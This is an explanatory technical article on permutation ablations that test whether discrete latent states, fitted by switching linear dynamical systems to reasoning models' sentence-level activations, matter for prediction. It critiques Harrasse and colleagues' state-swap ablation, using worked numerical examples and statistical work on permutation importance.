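# Permutation ablations as a test of whether a model uses its discovered latent states

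## What is a discovered latent state, and how is it recovered from a network's activations?

A permutation ablation is a statistical test of a simplified description of a language model's internal activity. The description has a handful of discrete states. At each moment the activity is in one state, and each state has its own rule for what comes next. Researchers call the states latent, or discovered, because they are not observed directly but inferred from recordings by a fitting algorithm. To run the test, the researcher keeps the fitted rules, shuffles which state goes with which moment, and measures how much worse the rules predict the activity.

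The *network* is the language model under study, and the *fitted model* is the analyst's statistical description of it. Most disputes about permutation ablations concern how far a finding about the fitted model applies to the network.

### Activations, traces and sentences

A modern language model is a transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, called its activation. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a shared communication channel between the network's components. Because the residual stream at a given layer is the sum of the token's starting values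 and everything the components have added so far, it is a natural place to look for what the network has computed.

Networks trained for reasoning write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One complete chain of thought is a trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter network's traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens on ten hard mathematics questions. They argue for using the sentence as the unit of analysis because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps of reasoning. Recording one activation per sentence turns a trace into a time series of a hundred or so vectors.

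One reason to expect a few modes in such a series is that reasoning traces have noticeable parts. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found the same phases repeatedly in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning network: a definition of the problem, a decomposition, repeated cycles of reworking, and a final answer. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) used a language model to sort each step into one of four kinds, then counted which kind followed which. Steps of one kind came in stretches. Computation followed computation with probability 0.715, although computation makes up only about half of all steps in the long run.

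Counts like these are discrete by construction, because the labeller had only a few categories to choose from, so the activations themselves provide more relevant evidence. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained sparse autoencoders (small networks that re-express an activation as a few active features) on sentence-level activations, and obtained readable categories of reasoning without supplying any in advance. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters numerical summaries of the reasoning steps and models the transitions between clusters. Sun, Dong and colleagues, in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found that mathematical reasoning passes through an ordered series of regions in activation space, which become easier to tell apart in deeper layers. This pattern could reflect a few distinct modes or a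 steady drift from start to finish with no modes.

### A system that switches between rules

The switching dynamical system turns this suspicion into something an analyst can fit. Statisticians use it for series whose rules change over time; Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, mention seasonal climate patterns and modes of human movement. In the linear version, two equations define it:

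P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

zₜ₊₁ = Aₖ zₜ + bₖ + εₜ, when sₜ = k

Here zₜ is the vector that describes step t, and sₜ is the state at that step, one of K. The first equation makes the states a Markov chain, which means the chance of moving to state j depends only on the current state i. The table T lists those chances. In the second equation, when the state is k, the next vector is the current vector multiplied by the matrix Aₖ, plus a fixed vector bₖ and random noise εₜ. The noise's covariance Σₖ, which describes its typical size and shape, also depends on the state. The pair Aₖ, bₖ is the state's *dynamics map*.

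Take two states and let z be a single number.

| | A | b | Rule | From z = 2 | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0 | halve | 1 | 0.9 |
| State 2 | 1 | 2 | add two | 4 | 0.8 |

A visit to state 1 lasts ten steps on average and a visit to state 2 lasts five, so the series spends two thirds of its time in state 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both states. If z is 2 and the next value is 3.8, that observation is about six million times as probable under "add two" as under "halve", so the state is almost certain. At z = −4, both rules predict −2, so the state can be inferred only from neighbouring steps.

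### From sentences to labels

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) fitted such systems in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* to compare networks before and after training for reasoning. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) presented an earlier switching model in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*. Three of the four pairs in the 2026 paper consist of a base network (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and a distilled version, which was trained further on DeepSeek-R1's output. The fourth pair is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The questions came from GSM8K (7,473 grade-school word problems), SVAMP (800 simpler ones), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (4,000 questions from many academic subjects).

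They sampled a full response to each question, split it into sentences at the punctuation, and took the residual stream at the last token of each sentence. In a transformer, the last token can draw on everything before it, so its activation can summarise the sentence. When they averaged over all the sentence's tokens instead, the states were less well separated and prediction was worse. They worked at one layer at a time, mainly a middle layer (layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance). They reasoned that early layers have not yet organised the computation and that the choice of the next word dominates the last layers.

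The raw activation has too many dimensions for a fit of this kind. A second, small network therefore compresses it into the vector z, using CEBRA, a method that comes from neuroscience. CEBRA is contrastive: it learns from pairs. Adjacent sentences of one trace form a positive pair, while distant sentences, or sentences from different problems, form negative pairs. Training minimises

loss = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ]

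where z⁺ is the neighbour, the z⁻ are the negatives, all vectors have length one, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. The loss is small when neighbours land close together and everything else lands far away.

An encoder trained to place neighbouring points in a trace close together may well produce long stretches in one state by itself. Harrasse and colleagues checked this by retraining it on random non-adjacent pairs from the same trace. The distilled networks still stayed in their states longer than the base networks in all 12 combinations of network pair and benchmark tested. But on GSM8K, the average probability of staying in a state fell from 0.74 to 0.50 for the base Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.82 to 0.76 for its distilled partner. So the encoder produced some of the persistence, at least in that base network.

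The states and the dynamics maps are both unknown, but knowing the states would reduce fitting each map to an ordinary regression, and knowing the maps would make the states easy to guess. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore alternates between the two, here for 50 rounds. In the expectation half, it holds the maps fixed and computes γₜ(k), the probability that step t is in state k. In the maximisation half, it refits each map by weighted least squares, so a step with probability 0.7 of state 1 counts 0.7 towards the first map and 0.3 towards the second. It also re-estimates T from the expected counts of each transition. EM can settle on a local optimum, and the reported results are averages over several random seeds.

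The probabilities γₜ(k) come from forward-backward smoothing. A forward pass through the trace collects the evidence about the state at t from the steps up to t, a backward pass collects the evidence from later steps, and the algorithm multiplies the two. Neighbouring steps can therefore settle an ambiguous case like z = −4. But the inferred state at t also depends on the value at t + 1, which it is then used to help predict, and this complicates any test that scores those predictions. The paper's equations are also inconsistent about which state governs the move from t to t + 1, since the definition of the system uses the state at t and the likelihood used for fitting uses the state at t + 1.

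Each step then receives a hard *label*, the state with the highest probability. The label omits that probability, so a step with a 0.51 probability of being in a state gets the same label as one with a 0.99 probability.

That leaves K. More states always allow a closer fit, so Harrasse and colleagues choose the K with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × log N

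with N the number of steps. The second term is a price on complexity. Suppose z has three dimensions. Each state then needs 18 parameters for its map and noise, plus its share of the transition table, and going from two states to three costs 22 parameters in all. With 100,000 steps, the third state pays for itself if it raises the log-likelihood by about 127, or 0.0013 per step. The runs typically ended up using between two and seven states to an appreciable degree.

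### Scoring the predictions

The usual score for a fitted system of this kind is R², the share of variance in the next step that its predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean, and it has no lower bound. In the two-state example, suppose four steps all start from z = 2, the first two in state 1 and the last two in state 2, and the next values are 1.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 3.5. With the right labels, the predictions are 1, 1, 4 and 4, and R² is 0.9. A single rule without states gets the same input each time, so it must always return the same number. Its best choice is the mean, 2.5, which gives an R² of 0. Applying each state's map to the other state's steps gives an R² of −2.7, far worse than using no states.

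Harrasse and colleagues fit and score their system on z, the learned embedding. An R² of 0.5 therefore means that the maps explain half the variance of z, not half the variance of the network's activations. The encoder has already arranged this compressed vector so that neighbours resemble each other, and an R² measured on it is not comparable with one from a different compression.

### Why the fit needs a further test

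The numbering of the states is arbitrary. If we call "halve" state 2 and "add two" state 1, then rename the labels and rearrange T to match, every prediction stays the same. The states are therefore identifiable only up to permutation, and Balsells-Rodas and colleagues include this in their definition of what a fit can recover. Harrasse and colleagues prove a version for the linear case. If the data really come from a switching system with a known number of distinct states, each reachable from every other, then a long enough record determines the maps and the transition table, apart from the states' names. They use such a system to approximate a network's activations and do not claim that the activations come from one. Because renaming states together with their maps changes nothing, the shuffle used in the test has to break the match between labels and maps.

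If the analyst asks for more states than the data contain, the extra ones can be clones, which are states that share the same map. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a system with clones can fit exactly as well as the true one. Clones therefore can't be detected from the likelihood, but the BIC penalizes the extra parameters they add.

A more serious problem is that EM returns however many states the user specifies, along with their maps, labels and a transition table, whatever the data look like. If the next step depends on the current one through a single smooth curve, a two-state fit will cut the range in half, assign a different map to each half, and predict better than a single line, because two straight lines follow a curve better than one. The BIC may well favor the two-state fit, since the improvement needed per step is small when there are many steps, but this would not show that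 the network has two modes. Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, report that a switching model of this family failed altogether to recover the phases of reasoning they were looking for.

A researcher who has a set of states needs a way to test whether they contribute anything. Interpretability researchers often use *ablation*, a method borrowed from experimental biology, in which they remove or scramble one part of a system, leave the rest alone, and see what gets worse. The part usually belongs to the network. For example, Bogdan and colleagues disabled attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that concentrate on particular past sentences, and accuracy fell further than when they disabled heads at random. Harrasse and colleagues instead ablated the fitted model. In their state-swap ablation, they shuffled the labels but kept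 the dynamics maps unchanged, and the predictions got substantially worse.

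## How does the state-swap ablation work, and what did it find?

The state-swap ablation changes only which dynamics map is paired with each label. The recorded activations and their order stay the same. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses "state swap" differently, to mean replacing an activation inside the running network.

### The procedure

The test runs as follows:

1. Fit the switching model to the traces. This gives K dynamics maps, Aₖ and bₖ, and a label for every step.
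2. Freeze every Aₖ and bₖ.
3. Predict each next step with the map that the current label selects, and compute R². Harrasse and colleagues call this score R²(id), for identity, because nothing has moved yet.
4. Shuffle the match between labels and maps, predict every next step again from the same current value, and compute the new R².
5. Repeat the shuffle 50 times and average the scores.
6. Report the drop: Δ = R²(id) − average shuffled R².

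The labels and maps must both stay fixed, apart from the shuffle itself. If the algorithm inferred the labels again after two states' maps were swapped, it would relabel the steps and undo the swap. Refitting the maps to shuffled labels would fit each map to a random selection of steps, making it close to the pooled map, the single linear rule that fits all steps together. The shuffled score would then fall only to about the score of a model with no states.

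The test also takes little compute. The analyst first computes the squared error that each of the K maps would make at every step. With 100,000 steps and four states, that is a table of 400,000 numbers. For each shuffle, the analyst then picks one number per step from the table and adds them up, without rerunning the network.

### A worked example

This example reuses the two earlier rules, where state 1 halves the current value and state 2 adds two. The trace starts at 8 and has six steps, labelled 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. The table gives each rule's prediction at every step, with its squared error in brackets.

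| Step | Current z | Label | Next z | "Halve" predicts | "Add two" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 (0) | 10 (36) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 (0) | 6 (16) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 (9) | 4 (0) |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 (16) | 6 (0) |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 (1) | 8 (36) |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (1) | 4 (16) |

The next values have a mean of 3, and their squared deviations from it add up to 22. With the original labels, the squared errors add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/22, or 0.91.

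The ablation then swaps the two states' maps, so every step labelled 1 uses "add two" and every step labelled 2 uses "halve". All six predictions are wrong, the errors add up to 129, and R² falls by 5.77 to −4.86.

Alternatively, we can keep each state's map and randomly shuffle the six labels. One possible result is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, where four of the six steps keep their original label. The errors then add up to 27, and R² is −0.23, a drop of 1.14. The average drop over all 15 distinct arrangements of four 1s and two 2s is 2.30.

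So one trace, with one fitted model, gives a drop of 5.8 or 2.3 depending on what the analyst shuffles.

### The paper describes two different shuffles

Harrasse and colleagues describe the test in two places, and the descriptions do not match. In the main text, they refer to randomly permuted assignments, which most naturally means reassigning the labels among the time steps (a *time shuffle*). In an appendix, they describe permuting the mapping between the inferred states and their dynamics (a *map shuffle*), which keeps the sequence of labels the same but changes which dynamics map goes with each state.

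They disturb different things:

| | Map shuffle | Time shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the state switches | kept | lost |
| Lengths of the runs in one state | kept | lost |
| Which steps share a state | kept | lost |
| How often each label occurs | kept | kept |
| How often each map is used | changed | kept |

In the example, the map shuffle keeps the switches after steps 2 and 4 and the three runs of two steps each, but it reduces the uses of "halve" from four to two. The time shuffle still uses "halve" four times, but it increases the number of switches from two to four.

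The map shuffle seems slightly more likely than the time shuffle. The appendix, which has the more explicit description, presents the shuffle as a permutation of the state labels and calls the unshuffled condition the identity, which fits a map shuffle. But 50 permutations is a strange number for a map shuffle when there are only two or three states, since the analyst would keep drawing the same few. The appendix also describes the drop as the effect of not applying the correct map "at the correct time step", which sounds more like a time shuffle. As of May 2026, the README in the project's public code repository, withmartian's *Reasoning Policy Controllers in Fine-Tuned Models*, described the research's aims and general methods but didn't mention the ablation.

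It matters whether the ablation shuffled the maps or the time steps. Suppose a fitted model always switches states one step late. If each state lasts many steps, most steps still have the right label, so swapping the maps between states would ruin nearly all the predictions. The large drop in performance would not reveal the late switches, because the map shuffle leaves their timing unchanged. A time shuffle does change the timing, but it also breaks up the long runs of each state, so its drop doesn't isolate the effect of misplaced switches either.

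### How many shuffles there are

With K states, there are K! ways to assign the maps to the states, including the identity, which changes nothing. That leaves one alternative for two states, five for three, 23 for four, and 5,039 for seven. When K is small, the analyst can try every alternative instead of sampling.

If the analyst does sample permutations, they must exclude the identity, which leaves the states unchanged and so causes no drop. With two states, about half of 50 random draws would be the identity, so the average drop would be about half its proper size (2.9 instead of 5.8 in the example). With three states, the identity makes up a sixth of the draws on average, and with five or more it hardly matters.

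A permutation other than the identity can still leave some states with their own maps. If the maps are shuffled at random, with the identity allowed, each of the K states keeps its own map with probability 1/K, so on average one state keeps its map, whatever the value of K. Any given step therefore uses the right map with probability 1/K.

For the time shuffle, the corresponding share depends on how evenly the fitted model uses its states. Let pₖ be the share of steps in state k. A step in state k draws the label k again with probability pₖ, and steps of this kind make up a share pₖ of the whole, so the expected share of steps that keep the right label is

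p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

In the example this is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9, which is about 3.3 of the six steps. When all states are equally common, the sum equals 1/K, the same as for the map shuffle. Otherwise it is larger. If a fitted model spends 70% of its steps in one state and 10% in each of three others, a time shuffle leaves 52% of its labels unchanged, compared with 25% for a map shuffle, so more than half of the time-shuffled predictions are the same as the originals.

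All of this affects the size of the drop independently of the maps themselves, so comparing drops between networks is risky. At the last layer, the base Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used effectively two states on MMLU-Pro, while its distilled partner used about seven. A map shuffle that allows the identity leaves on average half of the base network's steps correct but only a seventh of its partner's, which favours a larger drop for the partner. Excluding the identity favours a larger drop for the base network, because none of its steps stay correct while about a seventh of its partner's still do.

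The count also limits the use of the map shuffle as a significance test. In a permutation test, the p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the original, that score at least as well as the original, so it can't be smaller than 1/K! for K states. That minimum is 0.5 for two states and 0.17 for three, so a map shuffle needs at least four states to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A time shuffle has no such limit in practice, because even one trace of 100 steps, split evenly between two states, has about 10²⁹ arrangements.

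### What Harrasse and colleagues found

The original assignment beat the shuffled ones in every combination of network, benchmark and layer that Harrasse and colleagues tested, and the drop from shuffling was larger in late layers. They show this in two charts, one for earlier layers and one for late layers, with no table of values. The caption calls the earlier layers "early", but the text calls them intermediate. Elsewhere the paper mainly uses a middle layer and the last layer of each network, so "early" probably means the middle.

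For scale, the paper reports that at the middle layers, on GSM8K and SVAMP, the fitted models had an ordinary R² of 0.45 to 0.65 for the base networks and 0.24 to 0.48 for the distilled ones. If the state-swap scores started near these values, a drop of more than 0.65 would mean that the shuffled maps did worse than always guessing the mean.

Harrasse and colleagues also tested a milder swap, predicting one network's traces with the whole system fitted to its partner. For the distilled Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, R² fell from 0.455 to 0.333 when the system came from the base network. Across six such comparisons, R² fell by an average of 25% for the distilled networks and, with the swap reversed, 17% for the base networks. These tests kept each borrowed map matched to its own state. Mismatching them, as the state-swap ablation does, could well reduce R² further.

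A drop differs from a gain, which is a switching model's improvement over the pooled map. The gain compares the states with the best single rule, while the drop compares them with rules applied in the wrong places. On held-out traces, Carson and Reisizadeh's four-state switching model had an R² of about 0.68, against 0.51 for a single linear map, so the gain was 0.17. In the six-step example, the best straight line through all the steps has an R² of 0.06, so the gain is 0.85, while the drop is 5.8 or 2.3.

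### What they conclude from it

Harrasse and colleagues read the drop as evidence that the states "are not interchangeable clusters". They think each state corresponds to a different rule for how the activations evolve, and that the fitted model predicts well only when it applies these rules at the right times.

A clustering algorithm can divide almost any set of activations into groups, and even well-separated groups may not differ in what happens next. If every group followed the same rule, swapping their maps would not change the model's predictions. A positive drop rules this out for the fitted model. It shows that at least some of the maps make different predictions at the values where the model uses them, and that the original labels choose among them better than the shuffled labels do.

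The swap also controls for the number of parameters. In simpler comparisons, a model with more states may fit better merely because it has more parameters. Harrasse and colleagues designed the swap to separate the identity of the states from "the mere existence of multiple experts", where an expert is one of the maps. The shuffled model has the same maps, number of parameters and data as the original, so extra parameters alone can't explain why it predicts worse. Extra parameters could still have helped to produce the difference between the maps, since EM fits each map to the steps that suit it.

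The ablation changes only which equation the analyst applies to a recording, after the network has finished running. In the abstract, Harrasse and colleagues nonetheless present it as a causal intervention showing that the states are "functionally meaningful", alongside an experiment that steered a base network's activations while it was generating text.

Their reading of the late layers is harder to accept. They take the larger drop there as a sign that the network's reasoning policy consolidates as the residual stream approaches the output. But they avoided the last layers because the choice of the next word dominates there, and they add that activations at the last layer tend to collapse into a few modes of token prediction. These modes could also produce a large drop. A sentence about to be followed by "Wait" and one about to be followed by an equation might well need different maps,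 even if the network is following the same policy. Each layer was also fit separately, with its own learned embedding, so some of the growth in the drop with depth may come from the embeddings.

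## What does the size of the drop measure?

The size of the drop depends on how much the maps' predictions differ at the points where the shuffle applies them. With hard labels and maps fitted by ordinary least squares, an exact equation relates the drop to these differences.

### The drop identity

At a given step, x is the current vector, y is the next one, and state k's map predicts y as mₖ(x) = Aₖx + bₖ. If the step's own label is s, the residual e = y − mₛ(x) is the part of y that the correct map doesn't predict.

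Within each state, least squares leaves residuals that average zero and are uncorrelated with x. If they were still correlated with x, changing the map's slope slightly would reduce the error. The difference between two maps is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the residuals are uncorrelated with that difference too.

Now predict the step with the wrong map, j. The error becomes e + (mₛ(x) − mⱼ(x)), and its square has three parts:

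|e|² + 2 e·(mₛ(x) − mⱼ(x)) + |mₛ(x) − mⱼ(x)|²

The first part is the original squared error. The middle part sums to zero over the steps of a state. Only the last part is left, so

average drop = (mean squared gap between the right and the substituted map's predictions) / (total variance of the next step)

This is the drop identity. For a map shuffle, it holds for every permutation, because all the steps in a state move to the same new map. A single time shuffle can leave a remainder from the middle part, but this remainder averages to zero over all shuffles, because every step has the same chance of receiving a given label. The average over 50 random shuffles should be close to zero.

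We can check this on the six-step trace from earlier after refitting its maps by least squares, which replaces "halve" with 0.6z − 1 and keeps "add two". The squared errors then add up to 0.8 with the right maps and 139.6 after a full swap, a rise of 138.8. The squared gaps between the two maps' predictions also add up to 138.8. With the original "halve", which was not fitted to the data, the error rises by 127 but the squared gaps add up to only 111. The middle part accounts for the other 16.

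### The drop cannot be negative on the fitting data

In the exact case, the average drop is a mean of squares, so it is never negative, whatever the labels. An analyst could assign the labels by tossing a coin, fit one map to the heads and another to the tails, and still find that shuffling makes the predictions worse on average. A positive drop on the fitting data is therefore guaranteed, and only its size is informative.

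Coin-flip labels give a small drop if there is enough data, because the two maps then differ only by chance. If z is a single number and noise makes up 64% of the variance, a full swap lowers R² by about 0.05 with 100 steps and about 0.00005 with 100,000. A large drop in a large dataset means that the labels correspond to something in the data, but this may be the next value itself if the algorithm saw it when choosing the labels.

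The guarantee does not hold on held-out data, because the residuals of new steps can be correlated with x. Labels assigned by coin flip then give a negative drop as often as a positive one.

For the fits by Harrasse and colleagues, the identity is only approximate. They weight each step by its state probabilities instead of using hard labels, and they add a light penalty of 10⁻⁴ to keep the maps from growing too large. Neither matters much if most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. But their scoring seems to depart further from the exact case, where the gain can't be negative because the fit could use the pooled map for every state. They report gains between −0.05 and −0.44 when they scramble the sentences before fitting. Held-out scoring could produce these negative gains, as could a mismatch between the labels used for fitting and those used for prediction.

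The paper's appendix contains a closely related identity that splits the prediction error into noise plus the gap between the right map and the map used. Its proof assumes that the data come from a real switching system whose noise averages zero given the state and the current value. The least-squares version holds for any data, which is why a positive drop is weak evidence that the data contain states.

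### With the same inputs in every state, the drop is twice the gain

If the current vectors follow the same distribution in every state, so that only the rule changes between states, the pooled map is the average of the states' maps, weighted by each state's share of the steps. The gain is then the variance among the states' maps, meaning their average squared distance from the pooled map, divided by the total variance.

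A time shuffle effectively gives each step a map drawn at random, so the drop compares two independent draws from the same collection of maps. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. The average time-shuffle drop is therefore exactly twice the gain.

Suppose two states are equally common, and their maps multiply the current value by 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 in both states, and the noise has variance 0.6, so the total variance of the next value is 1.

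| Prediction | R² | Change from the right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 0.40 | |
| Pooled map (slope 0.6) | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Time shuffle | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Full swap | 0.24 | −0.16 |

The states add 0.04. The time shuffle produces a drop of twice that gain, and the full swap produces a drop of four times the gain, because the full swap gives every step the wrong map while the time shuffle leaves half the steps with the correct one. The full-swap multiple also depends on how evenly the fitted model uses its states. If one of two states takes 90% of the steps, the full-swap drop is about 11 times the gain.

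So even in the most favorable setting, a drop of 0.16 could come from states that improve the prediction by 0.04.

### A smooth curve can produce an enormous drop

When fitted states occupy different regions, as they often do, a shuffle applies their maps to inputs far from any they were fitted to. The predictions are then extrapolations, and the drop can grow almost without limit.

Let x be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the next value be x², without noise. This system follows one smooth curve and has no hidden states. An analyst who asks for two states may well get one for each half of the range. The best line is −x − 1/6 on the left half and x − 1/6 on the right half, and together they reach an R² of 0.94. The pooled line is flat, with an R² of 0, so the gain is also 0.94.

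After a full swap, the two predictions differ by 2x at every point. The mean of (2x)² is 4/3 and the variance of x² is 4/45, so R² drops by 15, to −14.1. At x = 1, where the next value is 1, the right-hand line predicts 0.83 and the left-hand line predicts −1.17, although x² is never negative. A time shuffle leaves half the labels correct, so it lowers R² by 7.5, which is eight times the gain instead of twice.

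Adding states widens the gap between the drop and the gain. With four equal pieces instead of two, the gain rises only from 0.94 to 0.996, because two lines already follow the curve closely. But the time-shuffle drop rises from 7.5 to 10.8, because the outer pieces have steeper lines and lie further apart.

Harrasse and colleagues' encoder scales its vectors to length one during training, which limits how far apart two inputs can be. This limit gives little protection, because x in this example also stays between −1 and 1.

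Poorly estimated maps are another problem. If a state has 100 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and inputs with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error of its slope is 2. This error hardly affects predictions inside the state, but three units away the prediction will typically be off by about 6, even if one straight line describes all the data.

The real fits may have separated inputs. In the representative traces that Harrasse and colleagues plot from Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the distilled network moves through separate clusters, while the base network moves among neighbouring regions. If this is typical, a shuffle forces longer extrapolations on the distilled network, and its drop will be larger for that reason alone.

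### Statisticians have had this argument about permutation importance

The time shuffle is a special case of a much older method, now known as permutation importance. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) measured how much a prediction depends on a variable by shuffling that variable's values among the cases, without refitting the model, and recording the rise in error. In the state-swap ablation, the label is the shuffled variable, and the current vector corresponds to all the other variables.

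Breiman noticed that shuffling a variable can raise the error a lot even when the variable adds little to the others. In a diabetes dataset, shuffling variable 2 raised the error most, followed by variable 8. A forest that used variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6, which ranked third, reduced it to 26.4%. Variable 8 carried much of the same information as variable 2, so the forest relied on it but could do almost as well without it. The same can be true of a label, since the current vector may already contain most of the label's information.

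The factor of two also appears elsewhere in this literature. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that when each variable contributes separately to the outcome, a variable's permutation importance is twice the variance of its contribution. For a switching model, this covers states that share the matrix A and differ only in the constant b. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, obtained a more general result. For a perfect predictor scored by squared error, permutation importance is the mean squared change in the prediction, as in the drop identity, and equals twice a standard measure of the variable's total effect.

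The best-known critique of the method is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021). If two variables are correlated, shuffling one creates combinations that hardly occur in the data, so the fitted model has to extrapolate. The paper's 2019 version shows how this goes wrong in an example with two correlated variables, only one of which affects the outcome. Random forests fall back on averages over distant cases, which makes the irrelevant variable look important. The predictions of neural networks trained on the same kind of data diverge more the farther the inputs are from that data. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when shuffled, but quite unimportant when a new forest was trained after the shuffling.

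A linear map extrapolates in a more orderly way than a forest, because it continues in a straight line, but the x² example shows that its predictions can still be badly wrong. The label and the current value are strongly dependent in that example, because the sign of x determines the label, so every swapped step combines a value and a label that never occur together in the data.

One remedy is to restrict the shuffle. Borgonovo and colleagues replace a variable only with values that are plausible given the others, so that the new points resemble real ones. Labels could similarly be exchanged only between steps with similar current vectors. On the x² curve, if only the tenth of the steps with x between −0.1 and 0.1 can exchange labels, swapping the maps for all of those steps gives a drop of about 0.04 instead of 15. In the example with slopes 0.8 and 0.4, a similar restriction would change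 almost nothing, because every value of x occurs equally often in both states. A drop that remains under the restriction therefore comes from maps that give different outputs for the same inputs, which is closer to what "different rules" should mean.

The other remedy is to remove the variable and fit again. The title of the 2021 paper alludes to this when it says that importance requires "at least one more model". For a switching model, removing the variable means fitting the pooled map and computing the gain.

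### The gain shows how much the states add

The gain from using the states is the improvement over the pooled map, which a researcher who doubted the states would use instead. Beating a forecast that applies the states' maps in the wrong places proves little, because nobody would forecast that way.

With two states and a full swap, the drop limits how large the gain can be. A map halfway between the two states' maps differs from each step's own map by half the gap, which adds a quarter of the squared gap to the squared error. The pooled map does at least as well as this halfway map, so on the fitting data the gain is at most a quarter of the drop. The drop sets no lower limit on the gain, which can be close to zero even when the drop is huge.

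Carson and Reisizadeh tested their switching model by removing parts of it and comparing the simplified models on held-out traces. They used the refitting approach and did not shuffle any labels.

| Fitted model | R² |
|---|---|
| Four states, in 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four states, without the reduction to 40 dimensions | 0.60 |
| One state, in 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Single linear map | 0.51 |
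| Four states that each add only a constant | 0.35 |

Going from one state to four adds 0.16. (The main text reports about 0.68 for the full model instead of 0.74, which explains the smaller figure in the earlier comparison with a single linear map.) Carson and Reisizadeh call the last row "no state-dependent drift", where "state" means the current activation. In that row, the fitted model still switches among its four modes, but each mode only adds a fixed vector to the current activation. Removing this dependence on the current activation lowers the result by 0.39, compared with 0.16 for removing the switching, so most of what this model predicts about the next sentence comes from a linear rule that needs no states.

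They found that the states improved the fit more in traces where misinformation prompts pushed a network towards a false belief. On Llama-2-70B, a three-state model had an R² of 0.72, while the R² for a linear model was 0.35 in their table and roughly 0.45 in their text. Those traces tended either to stay factual or to abruptly accept the falsehood, so distinct modes are more plausible there to begin with.

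The gains that Harrasse and colleagues report on ordinary reasoning are smaller:

| Benchmark | Network pair | Gain, base | Gain, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.116 | 0.042 |

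All twelve gains are positive, ranging from 0.035 to 0.116. For Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the middle-layer fits reached an R² of 0.65 for the base network and 0.46 for the distilled one. If the gains in the table come from comparable fits, a single linear map explains well over four fifths of the variance that the switching model does.

In all six pairs, the states help predict the next step more in the base network, which had no reasoning training, than in the network trained for reasoning. The average gain is 0.080 for the base networks and 0.048 for the others. This seems to conflict with the paper's main conclusion that training for reasoning gives a network a richer organisation of states. The two can be reconciled because that conclusion rests mostly on how the states follow one another, not on how well they predict.

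These figures also give a rough estimate of an uninflated drop. If the inputs were alike in all states, the time-shuffle drops would be twice the gains, or 0.07 to 0.23. Drops well above that range would suggest that the maps are extrapolating. Reporting the drop and the gain together for the same fit would let readers check this.

The gain also has weaknesses. It is 0.94 on the x² curve, which has no states, because the pooled rule has to be a straight line. A pooled quadratic would predict perfectly, so states would add nothing. A fairer test of discrete states would therefore also compare them with a single flexible curve.

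The gain can also understate real states. Suppose a series has two states, one where z hovers around −1 and one where it hovers around +1, with a spread of 0.1 in each, and that it rarely switches. The current value identifies the state, so one line through both clusters predicts nearly as well (R² of 0.98) as a separate map for each state (0.99). The gain is only 0.01, while a full swap produces a drop of about 4. The states are real, but the label adds almost nothing to a prediction that already uses the current value. A small gain therefore doesn't rule out distinct modes. In this example the drop responds to them, but it responds just as strongly to the x² curve.

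### Swapping two states at a time can expose duplicates

An average over many shuffles doesn't show which states matter. Swapping the maps of just two states is more informative. By the drop identity, the resulting drop depends only on the gap between those two maps, measured at the steps in those two states. If the states have the same map, the gap and the drop are both zero.

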